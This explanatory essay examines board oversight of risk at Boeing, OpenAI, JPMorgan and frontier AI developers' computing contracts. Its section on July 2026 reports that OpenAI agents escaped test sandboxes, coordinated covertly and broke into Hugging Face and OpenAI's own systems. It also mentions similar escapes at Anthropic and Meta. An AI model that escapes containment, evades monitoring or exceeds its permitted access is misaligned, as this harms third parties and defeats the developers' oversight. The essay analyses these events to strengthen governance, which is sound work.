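Boeing's committee had independent members, relevant expertise and frequent meetings, but these were not enough. A committee also needs some information that management has not summarized. Boeing's committee could have read the FAA's letters and inspected factories before an accident. Directors of an AI developer could read the full results of safety tests and talk privately to the people who ran them, including outside evaluators.

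The committee also needs to set in advance which results will force a decision. Boeing's directors could have ruled out any increase in production while false certifications stayed above a set level. Managers would then have had to ask for an exception, which the directors would have had to grant or refuse. Without such a limit, each report showed only a known problem and a new plan to fix it.

The limit has to apply to whatever creates the risk. At Boeing that was the production rate, which the safety committee monitored but the full board approved. At an AI developer it is more likely to be a training run or a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but a committee that does so will face pressure from customers, investors and staff. It can defend a limit that the full board adopted beforehand more easily than an objection raised days before a launch.

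Someone outside the company must be able to enforce the limit if the directors give way. Shareholders are poorly placed to do this because they can usually sue only after the harm, and must then prove bad faith. The FAA capped Boeing's production 19 days after the blowout, while the shareholder suit over it lasted until August 2026, when it failed.

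## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: the power to halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to stop the company from releasing a model, even if the model has met all of the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a delay. This goes further than Boeing's safety committee, which monitored the rate of production but never capped it. Two months after the testimony, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into another company's systems during internal tests. The tests took place before any release, so there was no release for the committee to halt.

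### A nonprofit in control of a company

The nonprofit whose board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 still controls OpenAI. OpenAI had proposed a restructuring that would have ended that control, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised version. Their conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and, in more detail, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

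Under the revised plan the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation holds only 26% of the equity, according to Stokel-Walker. It has control because a special class of shares gives its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell a material part of the business or create other shares that can vote on directors. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken these rights.

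Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance profit against its public purpose. On safety and security matters, OpenAI's charter instead requires directors to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. A director who votes to hold back a profitable model because it seems unsafe is therefore following the charter, and shareholders would have little basis to sue.

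### What the committee may do

The committee is part of the Foundation's board rather than the company's. It oversees and reviews OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. Under the California memorandum, it may also order the company to reduce a model's risks, and may even stop a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow, so it does not have to show that managers have broken a rule. Delaware's terms are almost identical.

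The memorandum also requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions that relate to safety and security. This could be the committee's broadest power, because it might cover training runs and internal tests, whereas the explicit power to halt mentions only releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September and reported that OpenAI had not published the contract or explained which actions it covers. California's attorney general should have a copy, since the memorandum requires OpenAI to supply one.

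The committee's chair must be a Foundation director with no seat on the company's board. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives whatever information the company's directors regularly receive.

### One release, from first test to final decision

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that may be unusually good at hacking. Under its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the report and judges whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" threshold. A model with "High" cybersecurity capability could, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A "Critical" one could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human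 help. If the results are unclear, the group can ask for deeper tests, including trials by outside experts.

If the group decides that the model has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each and the risk that remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. After reading the report, the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards.

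The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without the group's participation. In the three lines model, the group is a second line that depends entirely on the people it checks.

The committee comes last. Under the framework it can review the decision and demand reports from management, and "the Board may reverse a decision".

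News reports differ on who makes the final decision about a release. Stokel-Walker reported that the chief executive does, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the committee can stop the release of a product. Both reports are accurate, but they describe different documents. The April 2025 framework makes the chief executive's decision final within management. The memorandum, dated six months later, binds OpenAI and confirms that the committee itself can halt a release, a power that the framework mentions only for the board. Altman can therefore refuse a release on his own, but he cannot proceed with one if the committee objects.

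It is less clear whether he needs the committee's approval before every release, because that depends on the unpublished contract. The committee's chair has referred in testimony to a "final review", which suggests that the committee examines at least some models before release.

OpenAI was slow to update its published rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, still refers readers to the April 2025 document for details of how the company decides on releases. Employees who followed that reference would not have learned that the committee itself could halt a release.

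### Nine directors on two boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published in October 2026. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee and runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Any committee member other than these two must therefore also be a director of the company. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, Kolter served on it with Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel, The Decoder reported.

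According to the scorecard, OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who served only on its own board, and Christiano's appointment on 9 September came about six weeks before the deadline. In July OpenAI had appointed two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw their appointments as preparation for a stock-market listing, which could come in 2027. OpenAI's website profiles both men's banks as customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

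Some directors have larger interests. The scorecard lists a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and Cerebras, a chipmaker in which D'Angelo and Altman both hold shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. Altman is the only director who is also an employee.

OpenAI can answer that the agreements already deal with these conflicts. The company's directors must ignore shareholders' interests when they decide on safety, most of them must be independent, and those who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give this training. According to the scorecard, OpenAI also dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement. This charge is weaker than it looks, because the memorandum preserves the legal mission in the nonprofit's certificate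 of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring.

The legal duty helps directors who already want to put safety first, but it is much harder to enforce against directors who persuade themselves that a profitable release is also safe. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

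Christiano's appointment is the best evidence that OpenAI wants real scrutiny, because a company looking for a compliant overseer would be unlikely to choose someone with his views. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members, the board and OpenAI's leaders took these issues, but that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

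A board normally chooses the members of its own committees, so the nine directors who also sit on the company's board could outvote Kolter and Christiano on who joins the committee. The nine could also try to narrow the committee's powers, though the Foundation would have to notify the attorney general first.

### Two requests for delay

When the attorneys general announced their agreements, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter provided some evidence in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said the committee's questions, or its requests for more data before the final review, had delayed a model on many other occasions.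 He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript.

This sworn testimony indicates that the committee affects when models come out, but it does not show what would happen if managers disagreed. Kolter described requests rather than orders, and Not For Private Gain found no public details of when or why the committee had made them. Managers may have accepted the committee's authority, or it may have asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. A case in which the committee held back a model that Altman wanted to release would be much stronger evidence of its power.

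OpenAI slowed down more visibly in August 2026, but it presented this as its own decision. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its unreleased Astra model and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it had paused its largest planned training run of this kind. The run restarted on 28 August.

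OpenAI's framework says that once a model reaches Critical capability, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still preparing the new version when Astra did. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need". The committee could still have judged those safeguards, but it had no published standard to judge them against.

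### The break-ins of July 2026

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, closed environments that keep a model away from other systems. By 12 May 2026 some of them were communicating through an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed that month but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

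Within days the agents had found another way to communicate and regained internet access. Over a weekend, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on its production servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI had not run its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these evaluations.

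Not For Private Gain drew on OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation for its review, but could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. It is also not public whether the committee had any part in the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the attack.

If the committee did not know, its power over releases could not have helped, because the agents did their damage during a test; if it did know, it let the evaluations continue. Either way, the best opportunity to involve it was on 27 June, 19 days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Boeing's rules required managers to tell directors about a serious incident within 24 hours. A similar rule at OpenAI would have worked only if it had covered any escape from a sandbox, because staff did not think the early signs were serious.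 OpenAI's summary of its incident procedure in the *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for notifying "appropriate internal teams" but does not mention the committee.

Anthropic and Meta also lost control of agents during tests, and their models entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and it has disclosed several other incidents. Fortune (2026) noted in August that outsiders could not yet judge whether the new security rules were adequate, because OpenAI had not released a full technical account. OpenAI published one on 26 August.

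### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The three researchers wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and addressed their appeal to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, because it was responsible for overseeing safety.

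OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI defended the decision in an internal memo as well as in public.

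The researchers replied that they had followed the working norms of the time and were not the source of a leak to the press. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers warned that colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. "If conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal", they wrote, nobody at OpenAI could know what conduct was acceptable.

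Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work, especially if the rule is vague or managers have not enforced it before. An outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar conduct to judge the dispute. The committee is well placed to examine all three and publish a conclusion.

The committee also has its own reasons to care, because the company had dismissed two of the people who worked on an investigation the committee was overseeing. Staff like these are among the few people who can tell directors about a problem before managers have summarised it. The memorandum does not specify whether dismissing safety staff counts as an action "relating to safety and security", which would need the committee's approval. If managers can dismiss such staff without consulting the committee, they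 have considerable influence over what it hears.

### The five questions

The committee has stronger rights to information than Boeing's directors used. It can demand reports from management, and the Foundation is entitled to free access to the company's research, models and employees where it reasonably needs them. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff. Without staff, they will mostly read what managers choose to send. In July the important information was in server logs and in the judgment of a few engineers, where a part-time director probably would not have found it.

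The committee has clear authority over releases, but its authority over training and internal testing, where the July attack began, depends on a contract that only OpenAI and the attorney general are known to have. Boeing's committee also lacked a limit that would force a decision. OpenAI has one, the Critical threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*, but the chief executive has the final decision on changes to the framework. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as it announces the change, the overall risk does not meaningfully rise and its own safeguards remain stricter than the rival's. The limit would be harder to change if changes required the committee's approval.

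Kolter and Christiano make the committee more independent than the board it belongs to, where nine of the 11 directors also have duties to the company.

OpenAI can probably withstand a short delay. Holding back one model threatens employees' jobs and shares much less than dismissing Altman did in 2023, and OpenAI managed to pause a major training run in August. A long halt just before a stock-market listing would be far more expensive. The Foundation would also lose money, since its stake in the company is worth almost $200 billion and funds its charitable work. Kolter's testimony does not show that the committee has faced a decision with such large consequences.

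Unlike Boeing's committee, OpenAI's also has an outside party that can defend its powers in court. California's attorney general could sue if the company ignored an order to halt a release. Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone.

California can also penalise OpenAI under SB 53, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken this law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53, but the document omits the company's strictest rule, that development must stop when a model reaches Critical capability. OpenAI could therefore argue that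 breaking this rule would not break the law.

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state can seek a remedy after such harm and can protect the committee's right to refuse a release, but the memorandum doesn't give the state the power to order the committee to refuse one.

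## JPMorgan, 2012: risk limits breached and redefined

OpenAI's Critical threshold is meant to stop development when a measurement passes a set level. Banks have used such limits for decades, and in 2012 they failed at JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States. One unit broke its risk limits more than 330 times in four months, and its trades lost $6.2 billion by the end of the year. The case became known as the "London Whale", after the nickname of Bruno Iksil, a London trader whose positions were large enough to move the market. The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The bank had published its own review two months earlier.

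### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day, though not on the very worst days. JPMorgan calculated it at a 95% confidence level, so losses should exceed the VaR on only about one trading day in 20.

Suppose a trading desk calculates how its current holdings would have performed on each of the last 100 trading days. On five of those days it would have lost more than $10 million: $11 million, $12 million, $15 million, $22 million and $40 million. Its VaR is $10 million. If its VaR limit is $12 million, the desk can add about a fifth more of the same holdings before it must stop or ask for permission.

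If the worst loss had been $400 million instead of $40 million, the VaR would still be $10 million, because VaR is the loss at which the bad days begin and doesn't measure how much larger losses can get. VaR also depends on the model used to calculate it. If the desk adopts a model in which prices move half as much, its VaR falls to $5 million even though its holdings haven't changed, and it can now more than double its position without breaking the limit.

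### How the position grew

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its head, Ina Drew, reported to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. A small part of the office traded credit derivatives, contracts that work much like insurance against borrowers failing to repay. The bank described this portfolio as a hedge that would make money in a downturn, when its loans would lose money.

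According to the Senate report, the portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, and to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. These figures are the face value of the debt the contracts covered, after subtracting positions that cancelled out. Late in 2011 the bank's managers told the office to reduce the capital the portfolio tied up. Selling the contracts would have meant taking losses, so the traders bought others they expected to offset the existing ones. The two sets of contracts did not move together as planned, and the traders kept buying.

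The office reported that the portfolio had lost $719 million in the first quarter, a figure that later proved far too low. Drew ordered the traders to stop on 23 March, but by then they held so much that they could not sell without driving prices against themselves. JPMorgan announced a loss of about $2 billion on 10 May and raised the figure to $5.8 billion in July. The bank still made a record profit of $21.3 billion that year.

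### Who owned the limits

The bank's overall VaR limit was $125 million, which Dimon and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, could raise. The investment office had its own limit of $95 million. The office's risk managers, a second line in the three lines model, monitored its limits. They had ties to the bank's central risk department, but the bank's review found the managers too weak and not independent enough of the people they were checking. The office's chief risk officer, appointed early in 2012, had little experience of managing risk.

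Every limit covered the whole investment office rather than the derivatives portfolio alone, so the traders could expand a small, risky business inside a very large and mostly cautious one. The office's risk committee could have noticed this, but it met only three times in 2011, and all its members came from the office itself.

### A higher limit, then a lower measurement

In mid-January 2012 the derivatives portfolio pushed both the investment office and the whole bank over their VaR limits. The bank's risk staff asked for a temporary increase. On 23 January Hogan and Dimon raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Dimon replied by email, "I approve". The bank also raised the office's limit to $105 million.

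According to the request, a new VaR model would soon lower the number. The bank began using it before the temporary increase expired. The analyst who built the model worked in the investment office, under the manager who supervised the traders, and had never built a VaR model before. A central group reviewed and approved the model on condition that the office automate the calculations. The office never did, and staff kept copying figures by hand between spreadsheets.

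In a later review, the bank found an arithmetic error in the new model. The spreadsheet was supposed to measure a rate's movement by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average, 105, gives 9.5%, while dividing it by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The error therefore halved the measured movement, and the bank thought it had probably lowered the VaR.

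In April JPMorgan told investors that the investment office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. In May it went back from the new model to the old one and corrected the figure to $129 million, which was 36% above the office's normal limit of $95 million.

The office had reasonable grounds for changing the model. Its staff thought the old one overstated the risk, and banks were revising their models anyway to meet new capital rules. But the office had just broken its limit and stood to benefit from a lower risk figure, so the reviewers had reason to be suspicious of a model that produced one within days. They could have run both models side by side for a few months and held the office to the higher figure.

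### Hundreds of breaches

The office also had limits on its losses in a simulated crisis, on its actual losses over short periods, and on two measures of its sensitivity to the price of credit insurance. By the end of March the portfolio had broken limits of every kind. One limit capped how much the office could gain or lose if that price moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. The office exceeded it in January and was more than 1,000% over it by April. Staff argued, with some justification, that the measure was a poor guide to the portfolio's real risk and that better limits were being designed, but no limit restrained the traders in the meantime.

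Automatic reports of the breaches went to the bank's traders, risk staff and senior managers. Under the bank's policy, a unit in breach was supposed to reduce its risk or obtain a higher limit, but nothing happened automatically if it did neither. The Senate investigators found that managers mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

A different model produced a much clearer warning sign. The bank was required to estimate how much the portfolio might lose over a year in an extreme case, and at the start of March the estimate was $6.3 billion. The office's head of market risk called the result "garbage". The estimate was so close to the final loss partly by luck, since the model estimated a loss that should occur about once in a thousand years. Even so, an estimate that large deserved an investigation, and the traders kept adding to the portfolio for another three weeks.

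The traders also influenced the losses they reported. These contracts had no single market price, only a range between what buyers offered and what sellers asked. The office had normally valued its contracts near the middle of the range. From January the traders increasingly chose prices at the end of the range that made their losses look smaller, and by mid-March one of them had recorded a gap of $432 million between his figures and the midpoints. The staff who checked the prices accepted any value within the range. In July JPMorgan restated its first-quarter profit, reducing it by $459 million after tax.

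### What directors and regulators heard

The three members of the board's Risk Policy Committee were the head of a family investment firm, the chief executive of the manufacturer Honeywell and the president of the American Museum of Natural History. None of them had worked in bank risk management. A separate group of directors reviewed the losses for the board and concluded that managers had not told the committee about the portfolio's problems before newspapers reported on Iksil's trades in early April. By then Drew had stopped the trading. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that the management review also blamed the investment office for failing to alert the bank's senior managers.

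That defence is stronger for the directors than for Dimon and Hogan, who had personally approved a higher limit in January because of this office. On 13 April, a week after the first press reports, Dimon called the matter "a complete tempest in a teapot". In early May, managers learned of serious weaknesses in how the office checked its prices, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that they had not promptly told the board's audit committee.

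The bank's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had more information than the directors. In January it received reports of the VaR breaches and learned that a new model would sharply reduce the VaR figure, but it did not follow up. Some of the bank's regular reports on the investment office then stopped arriving, and the OCC did not notice until April. When its examiners asked questions, the bank assured them that the portfolio was a hedge, and they briefly considered the matter closed. In 2009, a Federal Reserve team had recommended a full examination of the investment office, but the Federal Reserve Bank of New York never carried it out. beSpacific's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* summarises the findings of the Fed's inspector general, who traced the losses to weaknesses in the bank's governance, risk management and internal controls.

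### What JPMorgan changed

Dimon criticised the trading strategy when he announced the loss in May 2012. In July JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the investment office's "judgment, execution and escalation" poor. Drew had already left. The bank dismissed her senior managers in London and recovered about two years' pay from the people it held most responsible. ABF Journal (2013) quoted the bank as saying Dimon bore "ultimate responsibility" but had "responded forcefully" once he understood how serious the problem was. The board halved his pay for 2012, to $11.5 million.

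The executive who led the management review reported to Dimon, so the review was not independent of him. It said that he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, pointed out that the review described its views on Dimon as consistent with the conclusions "he himself has reached", and suggested that this might be flattery. The Senate investigators, who had no such tie to the bank, were considerably harsher about what senior managers had known and what they had said in public.

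JPMorgan added or rewrote more than 200 limits for the investment office, including limits on specific kinds of holdings. The office's risk committee began meeting weekly and added members from outside the office. Under the bank's tightened policy on breaches, described in its 2012 annual report, a unit that broke a limit had to reduce its positions or consult senior managers. A significant breach required further escalation if it lasted three business days or exceeded the limit by more than 30%. The investment office's breaches in January would have met that test within a week. But senior managers could still respond by raising the limit, as Dimon and Hogan had.

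Regulators and shareholders also put pressure on the bank. In 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators and admitted to the SEC that it had broken the law. That spring, all three members of the Risk Policy Committee won re-election with less than 60% of the vote, which is very low for directors who face no rival candidate. Two of them resigned in July.

### What makes a limit bind

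A unit subject to a risk limit should not control how its risk is measured. Checking the measurement is harder for an AI developer than for a bank. A bank can compare its VaR with the losses that follow, and if they exceed it on far more than one day in 20, the VaR model is wrong. A developer that tests whether an AI model can carry out a serious cyberattack hopes never to see a real attack to compare with its result. The result also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities, so a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. A developer can reduce the problem by giving a separate group control over the tests, and by running the old test alongside any new one until that group accepts the change.

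A breach should also have an automatic consequence. Forcing the unit to cut its position at once can be expensive. If JPMorgan had done this in March, its sales would have pushed prices down and increased its losses. A freeze on new positions would have been much cheaper. On 1 January the portfolio was about a third of the size it reached by the end of March, so a freeze at the first breach would probably have prevented most of the loss. An AI developer could similarly stop a training run and keep the partly trained model to return to later.

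The people who raised the limit in January 2012 did so while the office was in breach, without first finding out why. The increase looked prudent because it was small and had an expiry date. Companies sometimes need to raise their limits, especially when they are growing fast, but a better rule would require a unit to get back under its limit before asking for a higher one. The request would then go to a board committee with an independent explanation of the breach. The same rule would help with spending approval at AI developers.

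Even a well-designed limit works only if someone is able and willing to enforce it. Dimon and Hogan could have ordered the traders to stop in January, and the OCC could have demanded an explanation. They all knew about the breaches and did not have to justify letting them continue.

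## Computing contracts at OpenAI and Anthropic: who limits spending

A frontier AI developer cannot quickly cut its largest expense, computing, because it buys it under contracts that run for years. JPMorgan, by contrast, could have stopped its losing portfolio from growing within a day by freezing new trades. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed about $900 billion, nearly all for computing, and OpenAI was planning to spend almost as much by 2030. A finance chief, a board or an investor could in principle limit this spending, but it has kept rising at both companies.

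### From a yearly budget to a long commitment

AI developers use computing to train models, run experiments and answer customers' requests. With more chips, researchers can train larger models and test more ideas at once, so whoever controls the computing budget has considerable control over the company's pace.

Developers rent much of this capacity. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

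Directors who think the company is growing too fast can fairly easily cut a yearly budget, but take-or-pay contracts remove most of that freedom. Suppose a lab signs a new five-year contract every January, each costing $1 billion a year. Its bill for the fifth year is $5 billion, only $1 billion of which comes from the board's latest vote. If the directors then refuse every new contract, the bill falls to $4 billion the next year and takes five years to reach zero. By then, some of the people who approved the older contracts may have left the board.

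### The dispute over OpenAI's spending

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend around $600 billion on computing by 2030. The Information reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was concerned about whether the company could afford its commitments for AI servers and whether it was ready for a stock-market listing. According to the same report, Altman had kept her out of some key meetings and made her report to one of his subordinates.

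In April the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets and that Friar had warned colleagues the company might struggle to pay for future computing contracts. Altman and Friar called the claims "ridiculous" in a joint statement to Reuters (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*).

The denial is weak evidence, because a finance chief who publicly confirmed such doubts would make it harder for the company to raise money. Shares in Oracle, CoreWeave, Nvidia and AMD fell after the Journal's report even without such confirmation. Friar had publicly welcomed the spending a month earlier, when OpenAI raised $122 billion, but she could have sincerely supported the plan and still warned colleagues about its risks, which is part of her job.

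A finance chief forecasts the company's cash and tells the chief executive and the directors what it can afford. She may be able to refuse a small contract, but on the largest ones she can usually only advise. Her influence depends on access to contracts before the company has agreed their terms, and on access to the directors. If The Information's account is right, Friar had lost some of her access to both. Altman may have had ordinary management reasons for changing her reporting line, but the change would still have put another executive between her and the people who decide. A board can guard against this by hearing the cash forecast directly from the finance chief, without the chief executive in the room, before it votes on a large contract.

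OpenAI's directors have tightened their review of data-centre deals, and some have brought up the pace of computing purchases, according to a Chinese finance column, 理财方法集 (2026), in *OpenAI烧钱速度失控，CEO奥特曼会不会被董事会问责？*. The column describes this as a change of strategy rather than a challenge to Altman, but it cites only "public information", so the evidence is thin. Altman and D'Angelo hold shares in Cerebras, one of OpenAI's chip suppliers, and should not vote on its contracts.

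A July 2026 presentation put planned spending on computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion by the end of 2030, 43% more than the February target (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Part of the increase may come from including infrastructure, because the earlier figure covered only computing. Over the same months, OpenAI lowered its forecast of the cash it would burn by 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Stan explained that spending can rise while cash burn falls because partners finance much of the construction. OpenAI will presumably repay them through later bills.

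By December OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Friar, still finance chief in November, said OpenAI would press ahead with its data centres, Reuters reported in *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has made revenue the company's "north star" in a memo before a listing planned for 2027, according to Constantin's *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (2026).

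If Friar did give the warnings, OpenAI did not shrink its plan in response. It is too early to know whether the warnings were correct. OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to 理财方法集, so it can pay its bills for now. But the reported warnings concerned future contracts, and OpenAI's ability to pay for those depends on revenue tripling in 2027, to $105 billion, as forecast.

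### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Much more is public about Anthropic, because it had to disclose its commitments before it listed its shares in November 2026. Its filing of 2 November listed purchase and lease commitments of $895.4 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026)). Eight days later Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion was due within 12 months of the end of September (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)).

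Contracts worth about $213.8 billion, or 24% of the November 2 total, either include a right to terminate or depend on conditions not yet met. But the total excludes computing arrangements with no fixed price, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

Anthropic owes three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their machines: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Sean (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. Its payments are therefore postponed if a data centre is late, but not if an AI model is.

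Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. They can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and 79% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from pay-as-you-go services. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calculated that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its commitments.

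Anthropic's directors nevertheless had a good reason to approve long contracts. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and the company needed more computing capacity than it had reserved. That quarter it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year ones. Mainly because of these purchases, it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

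### Suppliers who also lend and invest

Lenders often restrain a company's spending because they want to be repaid. But several of Anthropic's financial backers also sell it chips or computing, so they profit when it spends more.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can cover rent on chips with $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, a chip designer. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so each $1 billion left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.54 billion. The high rate should discourage careless borrowing, but the arrangement also lets Anthropic use chips now and pay for them later.

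Google sells computing power to Anthropic, invests in the company and competes with it. Rijo also reported that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Such a condition protects Google if Anthropic's sales disappoint, but it gives Anthropic's managers another reason to release a model on time.

When Anthropic went public, it sold $26.0 billion of additional shares to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC (Anthropic (2026)). That is more than a third of the bills due in the following year, and some of it will go back to the same companies as payment for chips and computing. These investors have little formal power over spending. Their Class N shares carry no vote except where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

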